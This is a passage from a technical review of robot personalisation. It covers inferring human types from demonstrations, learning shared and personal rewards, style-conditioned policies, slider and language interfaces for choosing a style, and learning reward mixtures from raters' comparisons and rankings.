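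0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75.

A second observation of the same strength raises it to 0.9. In odds, the belief has gone from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1.

The planner uses a mixed-observability Markov decision process, in which progress on the task is visible and the person's type is hidden. For each possible action, it accounts for the reward and for how the belief about the person's type may change afterwards. The earlier rule of averaging the reward functions ignores this change in belief, so it misses cases where the robot does better by holding still until it has more evidence.

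Suppose a robot must bring a box to a worker's left or right. It scores 1 for the side the worker wants, −1 for the other side and −0.1 for each moment it waits. In each moment of waiting, it gets one observation, which indicates the correct side three times out of four.

| Belief in the likelier side | Expected score if it moves now | Expected score if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.48 |
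| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The last column assumes that the robot waits once and then continues optimally. So it should wait at 0.5 and 0.75 and move at 0.9. If each wait carried a penalty of 0.2, it should move at 0.75.

### Screws and a box

In the first of two applications, people placed screws in three positions and a robot drilled them. Eighteen people gave three sequences each. The researchers left out one person at a time, clustered the other 17 people's sequences, and then predicted the type of the person left out. Each time they found the same two types. "Safe" workers wanted every screw in place before any drilling, and "efficient" workers wanted each screw drilled as soon as it was placed. The predictions agreed with an expert's hand labels 96.5% of the time. Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the clear gap between the two types.

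They also simulated people who departed from their own demonstrations. At each step, the simulated person placed a random screw with some probability, and otherwise did what the real person had done. A rival method, which learned only from that person's own sequences, did about as well as the policy based on types when there were no departures, but got worse as departures became more common. The policy based on types performed steadily throughout, and did about as well as one that used an expert's hand-written model.

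This result is narrower than it sounds, because the simulated people varied the order of the screws, which had made no difference to the clustering. The simulations did not include a "safe" worker who became "efficient" halfway through, which would have been a much harder test of a method based on types.

In the second application, a hand-finishing demonstration, a robot held a large box while a person refinished its two sides. Data from six people gave two types, left side first and right side first. The robot tracked the person's hand and updated its belief about their type as they moved. In the run the researchers describe, the person first moved right and the belief in "right side first" rose, but the robot held still. Acting on those first few steps would have presented the wrong side, because the person then moved left. Once the robot was sure enough, it shifted the box to the left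 and rotated it.

### What users made of it

In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) then tested the box task with users. Fifteen people supplied demonstrations and another 36 worked with the robot, though the analysis covers only 30 of the 36. Each worked from four positions under three kinds of control: spoken commands, automatic control with types and rewards written by an expert, and automatic control with learned types and rewards. This time the researchers stopped adding clusters when doing so no longer made the groups much tighter. They found four types, which differed in whether the box went left or right and whether it was tilted and lowered.

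Participants filled in five-point rating scales after each session, and the researchers timed the task and how long people stood idle. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used either kind of automatic control than when it followed spoken commands. They found the learned version more responsive than the expert's version, but not significantly more responsive than spoken commands. The average times did not differ significantly.

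| Control | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 107.4 s | 33.0 s |
| Expert's types and rewards | 111.4 s | 8.9 s |
| Learned types and rewards | 102.8 s | 8.3 s |

The spread in completion times may matter more than the mean in a factory, where someone has to schedule the next job. Some people using spoken commands took a long time to work out how to bring the box to a comfortable position. Commands were faster than the learned policy at the far-left position, where only a few simple movements were needed, but slower at two other positions. Several participants said they preferred to be in control, and people who were quick with commands tended to like them.

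These four groups, however, reflect differences in circumstances rather than types of people. The researchers told participants where to stand and which side to refinish, and the best position for the box depended on those instructions. The same person belonged to different "types" within one session, and the robot could have taken the person's position as an input. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can infer something hidden about a person's needs and that people notice when it does, but it is much weaker evidence that people fall into a few lasting types.

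### A bookcase with two levels of choice

In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) had 18 people each assemble an IKEA bookcase, with 17 parts and 32 connections, in any order they liked. Two people may build it in the same stages but carry out one stage differently. Comparing their sequences connection by connection makes them look unrelated, even if a robot that fetches parts should do almost the same thing for both people.

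The method first rewrites each person's sequence as a series of events, where an event is a run of connections that need the same parts. It measures the difference between two people's series by counting the insertions, deletions and one-place shifts needed to turn one into the other, then groups people whose series are similar. This gave three high-level groups. Within each event, the method then groups people by the order in which they need the parts. Among people who attached all the shelves in one go, some did one side of the bookcase first, and others finished both ends of each shelf before starting the next.

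The robot infers a newcomer's high-level group from the events so far, then their low-level group, and fetches the next part accordingly. Nemlekar and colleagues measured how often the robot would have fetched the right part for a person left out of the clustering.

| What the groups are based on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Individual connections | 69.3% |
| Events | 79.6% |
| Events, then order within each event | 82.0% |

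Most of the gain comes from choosing better units to compare. The second stage adds only 2.4 points, and its two groups for the shelves have about three people each. The researchers also asked everyone to plan the order in advance and work as fast as possible, which probably made people more consistent than on an ordinary working day.

In an online version of the task, 52 people finished about 17% faster with the predicted help than with none. That comparison does not show how much of the gain came from recognising types rather than from having any help. A real robot arm then assisted two people, but the researchers had told those two which orders to follow.

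Predictions got worse at the points where people who had worked identically began to work differently. At such a point, the robot can fetch a part that both groups will need or wait for the next connection.

### Are there only a few types?

This approach assumes that people fall into a few types. Nikolaidis and colleagues start from the observation that teams use only a few high-level strategies even when individual preferences vary a lot, and Nemlekar and colleagues say there are usually three to five. Other researchers have adopted the assumption. For example, *The Online Coupon-Collector Problem and Its Application to Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reuses the models from the box task to simulate a robot that learns across many tasks.

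The samples are too small to rule out less common types. If one person in ten belongs to some type, a sample of 18 has a 15% chance of including none of them and a 45% chance of including at most one. A single example could just as well be an eccentric as a member of a type. With six people, as in the first box demonstration, the chance of missing the type is 53%. The tasks are also simple. A job with three screws leaves little room for a third strategy, so finding two types there is weak evidence of how many there would be in a kitchen.

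An engineer can check whether the list of types is complete by adding people in batches. If the number of clusters keeps rising, or if leaving out one person rearranges them, the list is incomplete. It then makes sense to recruit more people before collecting more demonstrations from each, and to keep a small cluster under review instead of merging it into the nearest large one.

The exact number may matter less than whether the groups are useful. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied simulated partners in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They trained pairs of players and then swapped partners between pairs, measuring similarity as

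s(A, B) = (combined score after swapping) / (combined score before swapping).

If pairs A and B each score 100 with their own partners and 80 after swapping partners, their similarity is 0.8. The method trains one specialist policy for each cluster of partners and picks one during play. In six of seven kitchens, it did at least as well as a single policy trained for all partners, and its results were similar with two to five clusters.

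This is a sensible way to define a type for a helper robot, because two people who move differently but are equally well served by the same help can share a type. It would avoid separating people by details such as the angle of an elbow. But identifying these types requires trying each kind of help with each kind of person, which is quick in simulation but slow in a workshop. Ni and colleagues tested no human players.

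### People between types, and people who change

Someone may place two screws, drill them both, and then place the third. The robot's belief about such a person usually doesn't settle near 0.5. Suppose each action is equally likely to favour "safe" or "efficient", by three to one in either case. After 24 actions, there is a 54% chance that one type is ahead by at least four actions. The odds are then at least 81 to 1, so the robot is about 99% sure of a type that describes the person badly.

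The engineer can recognise this case because the robot assigns a high probability to different types on different days, and even the most probable type predicts only about half of the person's actions. One remedy is to start with the type's reward and adjust it to the individual as evidence comes in, which Nikolaidis and colleagues suggested as future work in 2015.

People who really do change type need a different remedy. After ten observations that each favour "efficient" by three to one, the odds are 59,049 to 1. If the worker then switches to the safe method, the robot needs ten equally strong contrary observations to get back to even. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives an extreme case in which a person switches at random between a type that always does A and a type that always does B. Once both actions have occurred, each type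 has a probability of zero and the belief is undefined.

The paper also considers adding up the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This works in the extreme case but can fail for someone who never changes. For example, if a person always does A, and the two candidate types are "always A" and "A or B at random", the belief in the correct type settles at 2/3 however long the robot watches.

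*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a compromise known as fixed share. The program multiplies in the evidence as usual to get a probability w for each of K types, then moves every probability slightly towards equality:

w′ = (1 − α) w + α/K.

With two types, α = 0.1 and the same three-to-one evidence, the belief never rises above about 0.93, and three contrary observations are enough to reverse it. The belief also rises more slowly at the start, taking four observations instead of two to go from 0.5 to 0.9. A robot that required a belief of 0.95 before moving would never move, so the engineer has to choose α and the threshold together.

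The researchers tested this in a harder version of Overcooked by replacing a simulated partner halfway through. A version without sharing failed to recognise the new partner and scored less in the second half. In a study with 119 people recruited online, teams that included the full method scored significantly higher than teams with either of two rival methods. The program had never trained on human data. Each round lasted four minutes, so the study does not show how well the method would adapt to a worker whose habits change gradually over months.

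For some jobs, the robot doesn't need to assign the person a lasting type. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a person and a robot assembling four pairs of wire connectors. The person chooses the order and lines up the parts, and the robot pushes them together. The robot has to track which pair the person intends to assemble now, and it could do that without knowing whether the person will choose the same order tomorrow.

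### Newcomers who fit no type

At least four of the 18 people who built the bookcase belonged to none of the groups, and predictions were worse for them. A belief over types cannot reveal such people, because its probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the robot starts out thinking "safe" and "efficient" equally likely, and each of a newcomer's actions has a probability of 0.05 under "safe" and 0.01 under "efficient". After three actions the robot is 99% sure that the person is "safe", although both types predicted those actions very badly. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) warns that a model can be given all of the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong.

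So the engineer also has to check how well the best-matching type fits. A simple check is to compare the average probability it gives to the newcomer's actions with the average for known members of that type. If known members usually average about 0.8 per action, a newcomer's average of 0.05 is a clear sign that the type fits poorly.

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) turns this idea into a formal test. At each step, the program samples actions that the assumed type might have taken, then scores how well these and the real actions fit the type. It rejects the type if the real score would be very unusual for it. With randomly generated behaviour and a suitable scoring rule, its decisions were correct almost all the time. It was much less reliable at rejecting wrong models of players who react to others, because it did nothing to bring out the differences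 between the model and the player. It improved when the program's own player acted at random.

Those simulations ran for 10,000 steps, but the bookcase has only 32 connections, so in a single session the test will probably detect only people who are very unlike the type. An engineer can combine a person's sessions to make the test more sensitive, and can also have the robot vary harmless things, such as which of two needed parts it brings first, to see how the person responds.

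Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that when a robot has rejected every type, it should build a new model or fall back on a default, such as the policy whose worst-case outcome is best. For the box task, spoken commands would be a reasonable default, since some participants preferred them. Choi and Kim's rule, which reserves some probability for a reward nobody has shown before, also lets the robot start a new type, though one person's first few actions give it little evidence for defining one.

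An engineer who knows that a person doesn't fit a type still doesn't know why. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who always leaves a bulky object for the robot to carry, which may be a strategy or may mean that the person can't lift it. The paper describes each partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities instead of a type. Ten capabilities allow 1,024 combinations, so the robot can represent a partner unlike anyone it has met, and it can reuse the list in a different task.

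The program simulates the task with different lists and favours those that reproduce what the partner did. In 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, players often departed from the single plan the program predicted. Comparing their actions with several plausible plans gave substantially better estimates. The method assumes, however, that the goal and any preferences about how to reach it are already known. If that assumption is wrong, a worker who dislikes carrying the heavy panel will look like one who can't, and the robot will never leave it to them, though asking the worker would reveal the difference.

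## Policies that perform one task in each person's style

A robot that sorts people into types usually learns each type's reward from that type's data alone. This wastes information, because people who do a task differently still agree about most of it. User 1 and user 2 both want the mug to reach the table with the coffee still in it, so the arm could learn this from either of them. A robot can instead learn the shared part of a task from everyone's data and the rest from each person's own data.

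### A shared reward and a personal one

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, wrote this idea into the reward function. Their method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), gives style i the reward

R_i = R_0 + α_i S_i,

where R_0 is a task reward that every style shares, S_i is a reward for style i alone, and α_i is a weight that the engineer sets. R_0 and each S_i are neural networks. (Engineers can also learn personal rewards from ratings, which takes different methods.)

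The equation alone does not determine the split. Suppose the total reward in some situation must be 4 for user 1 and 6 for user 2, with both weights set to 1.

| Shared part | User 1's part | User 2's part | Sum of squared personal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 52 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

All three rows give the same totals, so the robot would behave identically under each. MSRD chooses between them by penalising large personal parts, which moves whatever the styles have in common into the shared part, R_0. *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations* (Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty as the square of the personal part. If so, MSRD chooses the last row, where R_0 is the average of the two totals.

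So R_0 captures what the demonstrators have in common, which is not quite the same as what the task requires. If nine styles out of ten keep the arm away from the chair, R_0 will contain roughly nine tenths of that preference. This does no harm as long as the robot adds a personal part to R_0. But if an engineer gives a newcomer R_0 alone as a neutral starting point, the newcomer gets the average of other people's tastes.

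MSRD learns the rewards by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), with a separate policy for each style. Training alternates between the reward networks, which learn to score demonstrated behaviour above the policies' own attempts, and the policies, which learn to raise their scores. Every demonstration helps to train R_0, but only demonstrations in style i train S_i, so each demonstration needs a style label. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clustering method could supply the labels, though any clustering errors would carry over into the rewards.

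MSRD was tested on two simulated robots. One balanced a pole on a cart in 20 styles, such as leaning it left or right, and the other moved forward on one leg by hopping or crawling. MSRD's shared reward had a correlation with the true task reward of 0.998 for the pole and 0.943 for the leg. A single AIRL reward for all styles reached only 0.51 and 0.89, because it rewarded some of the styles as well as the task.

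The estimated style rewards were less accurate. On the pole task, their average correlation with the true style rewards was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for AIRL rewards fitted to each style separately, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The tests also favored MSRD because the researchers generated the demonstrations by adding a style reward to a task reward. MSRD assumes this form, but real people's preferences may not follow it.

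In a table-tennis test, ten students demonstrated push, slice and topspin returns by guiding a robot arm by hand. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot struck 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The true reward is unknown, but when the researchers edited recordings of successful returns so that the ball appeared to miss, the average task reward fell from 1.48 to 1.28. They had told the students which stroke to play and kept only recordings that resembled it, so the labels were much tidier than they would be if people played however they liked.

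### Building a new person's policy from earlier ones

Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, removed the need for labels. Their method, FLAIR, takes demonstrations one at a time and first tries to reproduce each new one by mixing the policies it already has. The mixed policy's action is

a = w₁a₁ + … + w_M a_M,

where a_j is the action that policy j would take, and the weights w are at least zero and add up to 1. The program tries random weights, runs each mixture, and keeps the one whose states best match the demonstration. If the match is close enough, the newcomer gets that mixture. Otherwise FLAIR trains a new policy on the demonstration, and adds it to the collection only if it matches better than the mixture did.

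Suppose the robot has one policy that passes the chair at 20 centimetres and another that passes it at 40. For a newcomer who demonstrates 25 centimetres, the robot can mix the two policies with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. This works for people who fall between two types, but no weights will produce 60 centimetres, so a newcomer who demonstrates that distance needs a new policy. If one policy goes left of the chair and the other goes right, a mixture can also send the robot into the chair, as averaging motions can. FLAIR's matching step should catch this, because nobody will have demonstrated a path into the chair.

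FLAIR keeps the split between shared and personal rewards, and uses the weights to train the personal ones. A demonstration with a weight of 0.25 on a style should be a quarter as likely under that style's personal reward as the demonstration that founded the style. This trains each personal reward to measure how much of its style a trajectory contains.

Mixing policies took 77% fewer practice runs than AIRL to model a demonstration equally well, and 79% fewer than MSRD. After 100 demonstrations, FLAIR had only 17, 10 and 6 policies on three simulated tasks, but the researchers had made 95 of those demonstrations by randomly mixing five policies, so in principle five would have been enough. Modeling demonstrations from many real people would probably require more.

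They also ran a table-tennis study with 28 participants. One person taught the robot four strokes, and each participant then demonstrated a favourite stroke five times. Participants watched the robot play three versions in random order and rated how well each did the task and how well each matched their style.

| Robot's policy | Task score | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Best mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
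| Trained from scratch on the participant's strokes | 56.6 | 90.0 |
| Worst mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |

The best mixture scored significantly higher than both alternatives on both measures. Training from scratch came fairly close on style, but its task score was slightly lower than even the worst mixture's. Reusing policies may therefore help mainly with competence, since the earlier policies can already hit a ball.

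The order in which demonstrators arrive also matters. If the first few all play alike, the shared reward and the first policies will be narrow, and mixing those policies will not help someone who plays differently. Chen and colleagues suggest training on a varied set of demonstrations before the robot meets its users.

### One policy with a style code

An engineer can also train a single style-conditioned policy, which takes a code for the wanted style as an extra input. InfoGAIL (2017) learns such codes from unlabelled demonstrations, by rewarding the policy for passing as a demonstrator and for making its code easy to guess. Sreeramdass and colleagues write its objective as

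J = E_dem[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] + λ E_π[log q(z | s, a)].

The first average is over the demonstrations and the other two are over the policy's own behaviour. D is the estimated probability that a demonstrator took action a in state s, and q is the probability that the guessing network assigns to the policy's actual code z. Training adjusts the network that computes D to raise the first two terms, and adjusts the policy to lower the second and raise the third.

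The last term keeps the mutual information between code and behaviour high, meaning that watching the robot reveals a lot about the code. Without this term, the policy could ignore the code. With two equally likely codes, a policy that ignores them scores log 0.5, or about −0.69, on this term, and one that behaves in a clearly different way for each code scores close to 0.

Any visible difference in behavior between the codes can satisfy the term. If the arm wobbles under one code and not the other, the code is easy to guess, but the user gets a control that only changes the wobble.

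Sreeramdass and colleagues show the problem in a simple maze. Each demonstration runs from a start on the left to a goal on the right, and the demonstrations differ only in how high they cross the middle. When the researchers gave InfoGAIL's mutual-information term a large weight, its paths bunched together or strayed in ways unrelated to the demonstrations. A common fix, requiring similar states and actions to have similar codes, spread the paths out evenly, but many then failed to head for the goal.

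Their own method, Guided Strategy Discovery (GSD), first learns where variation matters. It splits D's score for each state and action into a common part f(s, a), between 0 and 1, and a part that depends on the code, and it penalises the second part, much as MSRD does. As a result, f should be high wherever demonstrators go, including the whole band of heights at which different people cross the middle. GSD then limits how much the guessed code μ can change from one step to the next:

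‖μ(s, a) − μ(s′, a′)‖ ≤ λ_C × distance × f(s′, a′),

where the distance is between the two state-action pairs and λ_C is a constant. With λ_C = 1 and a distance of 0.5, the code can change by 0.45 if f is 0.9 at the next step, but only by 0.05 if f is 0.1. Wandering into an irrelevant corner therefore does little to reveal the code, so the policy gains almost nothing by it. (The full rule also counts for less when the step starts somewhere irrelevant.)

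The researchers tested GSD on a robot that ran at various speeds, an arm that put an object down in various places, and a car that overtook at various distances. They divided each range into five bands and trained on some of them. Then they drew up to 50 random codes and measured how close the best one came to a target in a band left out of training. With 50 codes, GSD's error was 18% lower than the next best method's for bands between the training bands, and 25% lower for bands outside them. For the running robot, GSD had no clear advantage at speeds between the training bands.

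A user would have to watch 50 behaviours to benefit fully from that result. The demonstrations also came from programs and varied in only one respect. In a further test, an expert demonstrated push and lob strokes in table tennis. In simulation, GSD had both the highest rate of successful strikes and the widest variety of ball heights, but nobody checked whether players wanted that variety. GSD also cannot distinguish habits from preferences. If demonstrators hold their elbows differently without caring about it, f will mark elbow position as relevant because it varies among people who succeed at the task.

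### When style gets in the way of the task

Style and success can conflict directly. Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, point out that a robot told to crawl cannot go as fast as one told to run. They define a style as a label that a short program gives to each stretch of a trajectory, such as "slow" or "fast", so a robot can change style partway through. Their method, SCIQL, learns from existing recordings and scores each recorded action by

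A_style + σ(A_style) × A_task.

Each A is an advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the robot would otherwise expect in that state. The function σ, which ranges from 0 to 1, scales down the task advantage when the style advantage is low. Suppose an action has a task advantage of 3 but a style advantage of −2. A plain sum gives +1, so the robot would learn to favour the action. With σ, the task advantage shrinks to about 0.36 and the total becomes −1.64, so the robot learns to avoid the action. A large enough task advantage can still outweigh a negative style advantage, so the robot strongly tends to avoid such actions but isn't guaranteed to.

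On seven simulated datasets, SCIQL followed the requested style between 75% and nearly 100% of the time. On the hardest dataset, it did so 84% of the time, compared with 48% for the best competing method. Adding the task term improved task performance on nearly every dataset and reduced adherence to the style on only one.

Putting style before the task makes sense for a video-game character, and two of the three researchers work at the games company Ubisoft. It is a bad order for a robot arm holding hot coffee, which should give up the requested style if keeping it would mean dropping the mug. Petitbois and colleagues also tried putting the task first, which improved task performance but somewhat reduced how well the policy matched the requested style.

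### Choosing a style by pointing

Someone has to set a policy's style input, but most people can't interpret the list of numbers that encodes the style. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey) turns those numbers into a slider or a square map on a screen, so that users can click on a style.

PECAN trains one network to identify the task in a demonstration and another to place its style at a point on the map. A third network rebuilds the trajectory from the task and the point. People label only a few extreme demonstrations. For example, they might give the same label to the handover and the coffee pour that keep the arm farthest from the person. Training moves demonstrations with the same label close together on the map and those with different labels into different corners. This is meant to ensure that a slider position gives the same style in every task, and that moving the slider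 one way always changes the style in one direction.

The first study closely resembled the cup example. A robot arm handed over a plate, placed a cup and poured coffee, and a slider set how far it stayed from the person. Fourteen people tried to match distances the researchers had chosen. They could preview the first two tasks in simulation, but for the coffee they had to rely on what they had learned about the slider. They needed significantly fewer attempts with PECAN than with an earlier method that did not keep the slider consistent across tasks, and 11 of the 14 preferred PECAN. Their final motions were also somewhat more accurate, but not significantly so.

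Two driving studies compared clicking on PECAN's map with choosing between pairs of trajectories. In the first, ten people with no practice needed an average of 6.1 clicks or 7.2 comparisons to reach a target speed and following distance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, ten other people practised each method for ten minutes and then tried to reach four targets. They needed 2.1 clicks per target, against 3.9 comparisons, and nine of the ten preferred clicking. This is a good result for PECAN, which had to learn its map from demonstrations, whereas the comparison method was given speed and distance as the relevant features.

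The comments explain some of the difference. One person doing comparisons needed to change speed and distance in opposite directions, but the options often raised both or lowered both. People using the map complained that its axes had no labels and that equal movements did not produce equal changes. Labels would be hard to add automatically because PECAN doesn't learn names for the qualities it arranges.

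In all three studies, the researchers set the targets, so the results show that people can reach a style somebody has described to them. Knowing which style they want is harder, and many of the students in the earlier driving experiment could not recognise their own. Clicking around a map and watching what happens may help people with that too, but these studies did not test it. The participants also came from one university community, and the results provide little evidence about disabled users who would rely on such an arm every day.

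### Choosing a style in words

Many people would sooner say "more gently" than hunt for a point on an unlabelled map. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, let a language model move the slider for them. The robot learns a scale with one dimension, and training encourages distances on it to be proportional to differences in behaviour:

|z_i − z_j| ≈ β d(i, j),

where z_i is trajectory i's place on the scale, d(i, j) is the average difference between the states of two trajectories at matching times, and β is a constant. This addresses the complaint about uneven movements on PECAN's map. The language model receives the current position and a description of each end of the scale, such as "gently" and "firmly", and replies with a new position.

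Its instructions define "slightly more" as a move of about 10% to 20% of the scale and "much more" as 30% to 40%. On a scale from 0 (gentlest) to 1, a robot at 0.5 that is told "slightly more gently" should therefore move to between 0.3 and 0.4. This is sensible, but the engineer has decided what "slightly" means for everyone. If a user means a smaller change, the robot will overshoot and the user will have to correct it.

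The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm that wiped a table with varying pressure, and on a real arm that helped a person fold a T-shirt loosely or tightly. They used 30 demonstrations for wiping and 15 for folding, and described only the two extreme styles. TacStyle came closest to the requested styles on both tasks. Policies that took the words directly as input did about as well only when their training data included descriptions of every style. Making the scale proportional mattered for folding but had little effect on wiping.

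The difference was clearer with repeated requests. The researchers started from the tightest fold and asked five times for "a bit more loosely than before". TacStyle loosened the fold each time. The policies that took words directly soon settled on one tightness, and they reached about the same tightness when asked to fold more tightly.

Another language model wrote all the requests, so the study did not test how real people phrase them. People may well be vaguer, or ask for two things at once, such as "firmly but slowly", which a single scale cannot represent.

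### General robot models and personal wishes

Vision-language-action models already take instructions in words, so a user might be able to add a preference to the instruction. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated household scenes. They wrote 37 preferences of three kinds. Motion preferences concern the path or speed, such as avoiding part of the table. Skill preferences concern a particular step, such as picking up a mug by its handle. Profile preferences describe the user and affect what the robot chooses, so a user who likes to protect table surfaces should get a coaster under the mug.

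Each attempt gets a score of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for satisfying the preference, and the score counts only if the robot also completes the task. Of the six models the researchers tried without extra training, π0.5 did best. It completed 97.6% of tasks when given no preference to follow. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations that followed the preferences.

| Kind of preference | Success before | Satisfaction before | Success after | Satisfaction after |
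|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| Profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% |

The first two satisfaction scores before training suggest that the model did the task in its usual way and ignored the preference nearly every time, rather than following about a quarter of the preferences. The scores are exactly what it would get if every completed task earned the 1/4 mark. The six models do not include newer ones such as π0.7, which may follow preferences better.

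Fine-tuning clearly worked on tasks and layouts that the model had seen. In changed layouts, success fell to 37% and satisfaction to 28%. A model trained on ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards completed only 52% of tasks that had no preference. Mixing the two kinds of data kept that figure at 91%, but success with motion preferences fell from 90% to 67%. Mixing also helped the robot respond to hints such as "Guests will use them immediately", which should make it hurry. Satisfaction on such requests was 70% with mixed data and 43% with preference data alone.

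The most useful result for an engineer collecting demonstrations may be that about 2,250 demonstrations worked better when spread over five layouts than when concentrated in two. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks in the same layouts that expressed no preference also helped, probably because the model could then learn what the preference had changed.

Combining preferences was much harder. After learning two preferences separately, the model satisfied both together only 25% of the time. The researchers also gave it pairs of conflicting preferences and counted whichever one it satisfied better. Even with this lenient scoring, satisfaction fell from 63% to 48%, and the model didn't consistently favor either preference. If the two preferences came from two people in the same room, an attempt could get full marks while ignoring what one person wanted.

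When a preference conflicted with the task itself, the model completed the task 33% of the time, followed the preference 29% of the time and did neither in the remaining 38%. The last figure is the most worrying, because doing either one would at least have achieved something. Li and colleagues did not test whether a model can notice a conflict or ask about it.

### Where style ends and a different goal begins

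Li and colleagues define a preference as a constraint on how the robot reaches a goal, which leaves the goal itself unchanged. Other researchers have used style more broadly. In the tests of GSD, style included where the arm put an object down. In one PECAN simulation it included the position of the target bin, although Nemlekar and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the usual meaning. The profile preferences in LIBERO-PeRM can change which object the robot handles. On those tasks, all six untrained models scored the same on success as on satisfaction, so in practice a robot that ignored the profile had failed the task, even though the definition treats the choice of object as a preference and not as part of the goal.

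Whether a choice is a matter of style depends largely on how the task is worded. Bringing milk is a matter of style if the instruction is "bring a drink", but a mistake if it is "bring the juice". Li and colleagues relied on this when they made their instructions more general, so that the robot could complete the same task with or without the profile. In the banana example, the choice of shelf is a matter of style if everyone just wants the table cleared, but not if one teacher is trying to keep the fruit away from the cooked meals.

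An engineer can find out whether two people differ in style or in goals by showing each person the result of the other's demonstration and asking whether the job is done. If user 2 says the job is done but the arm came too close, the two users differ in style. If one of the banana teachers says the banana is in the wrong place, the teachers have different goals. This takes a few minutes and can be done in the same session where demonstrators rate replays.

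The methods in this section can fail badly when demonstrators have different goals. Suppose half the demonstrators put the banana on the top shelf and half put it on the bottom one. With a squared penalty, MSRD's shared reward would give each shelf about half the credit, so a robot using only that reward would have no reason to prefer either. An equal mixture of the two policies, or a slider set halfway between them, could send the hand to the crowded middle shelf. A slider for clearance avoids this problem because the robot still gets the mug to the table at every distance between 20 and 40 centimetres. A continuous style input is therefore suitable only if the robot can complete the task at every setting, and for the banana it would be better to have two buttons, one for each shelf.

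Even a real style can make the robot fail at its task when taken to an extreme. An arm that wipes too gently won't touch the stain, and one that carries coffee too slowly will deliver it cold. Before giving anyone the slider, the engineer should test the task at both ends and shorten the range to exclude settings where the robot fails.

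## Learning from raters who disagree

Ratings are quick to give, so an engineer can usually collect them from more people than would be willing to steer a robot arm. But each rating, a comparison of two clips, carries very little information, and many datasets keep only the clips and the answer. An engineer who wants to learn several reward functions from such a dataset has to separate them without knowing who gave which answer, which is sometimes impossible from the answers alone.

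### What anonymous comparisons can hide

Suppose users 1 and 2 of the cup example each answer half of a large set of comparisons, with β = 5, and the engineer doesn't record who answered. The close path beats the wide one half the time, and the middle path beats each of the others about 58% of the time. A single rater with weights of about 0.15 on both speed and clearance would produce exactly the same shares. The engineer would conclude that everyone is nearly indifferent, although both users have strong views, and more comparisons of these three paths would only make the engineer more confident in that mistake.

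The answers may not even show which path is the natural compromise. Users 1 and 2 would split every pair evenly if they made no errors. Two raters who rank the paths middle, close, wide and wide, close, middle would do the same, but their shared second choice is the close path.

More varied clips can help distinguish two raters who disagree from a single rater. If two clips differ only in speed, user 1 picks the faster one and user 2 picks at random, so the faster clip is chosen at most 75% of the time, however large the difference. A single careful rater who cared about speed would choose it close to 100% of the time when the difference was large. But this test works only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. It also can't rule out a single rater who clicks at random half the time, because that would produce the same 75% ceiling.

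### Why a ranking says more

Myers and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work implying that pairwise comparisons can fail to identify a mixture of reward functions, so they ask people to rank several trajectories instead. Each ranking provides several comparisons that all come from the same person, even if nobody knows who that person is. In the cup example, knowing where people rank the middle path is enough to identify the mixture.

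| Rank of the middle path | Users 1 and 2 | One imaginary rater |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 41% |
| Second | 79% | 34% |
| Last | 3% | 25% |

The two populations give identical comparisons, but a few dozen rankings would distinguish them.

These percentages come from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the choice rule to rankings. The rater picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. If M reward functions are present and function m accounts for a share α_m of the answers, the probability of ranking K trajectories in the order τ₁, …, τ_K is

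Σ_m α_m Π_i exp(r_m(τ_i)) / [exp(r_m(τ_i)) + … + exp(r_m(τ_K))],

with β absorbed into the rewards. The product runs over positions in the ranking, and each denominator covers only the trajectories not yet placed.

Myers and colleagues prove that unlimited rankings of K trajectories are enough to recover every reward function and its share, provided that

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For K = 6 the right side is 2! = 2, so rankings of six cover two objectives. For K = 8 it is 3! = 6, so rankings of eight cover six. Rankings of four or five are guaranteed to work for only one objective.

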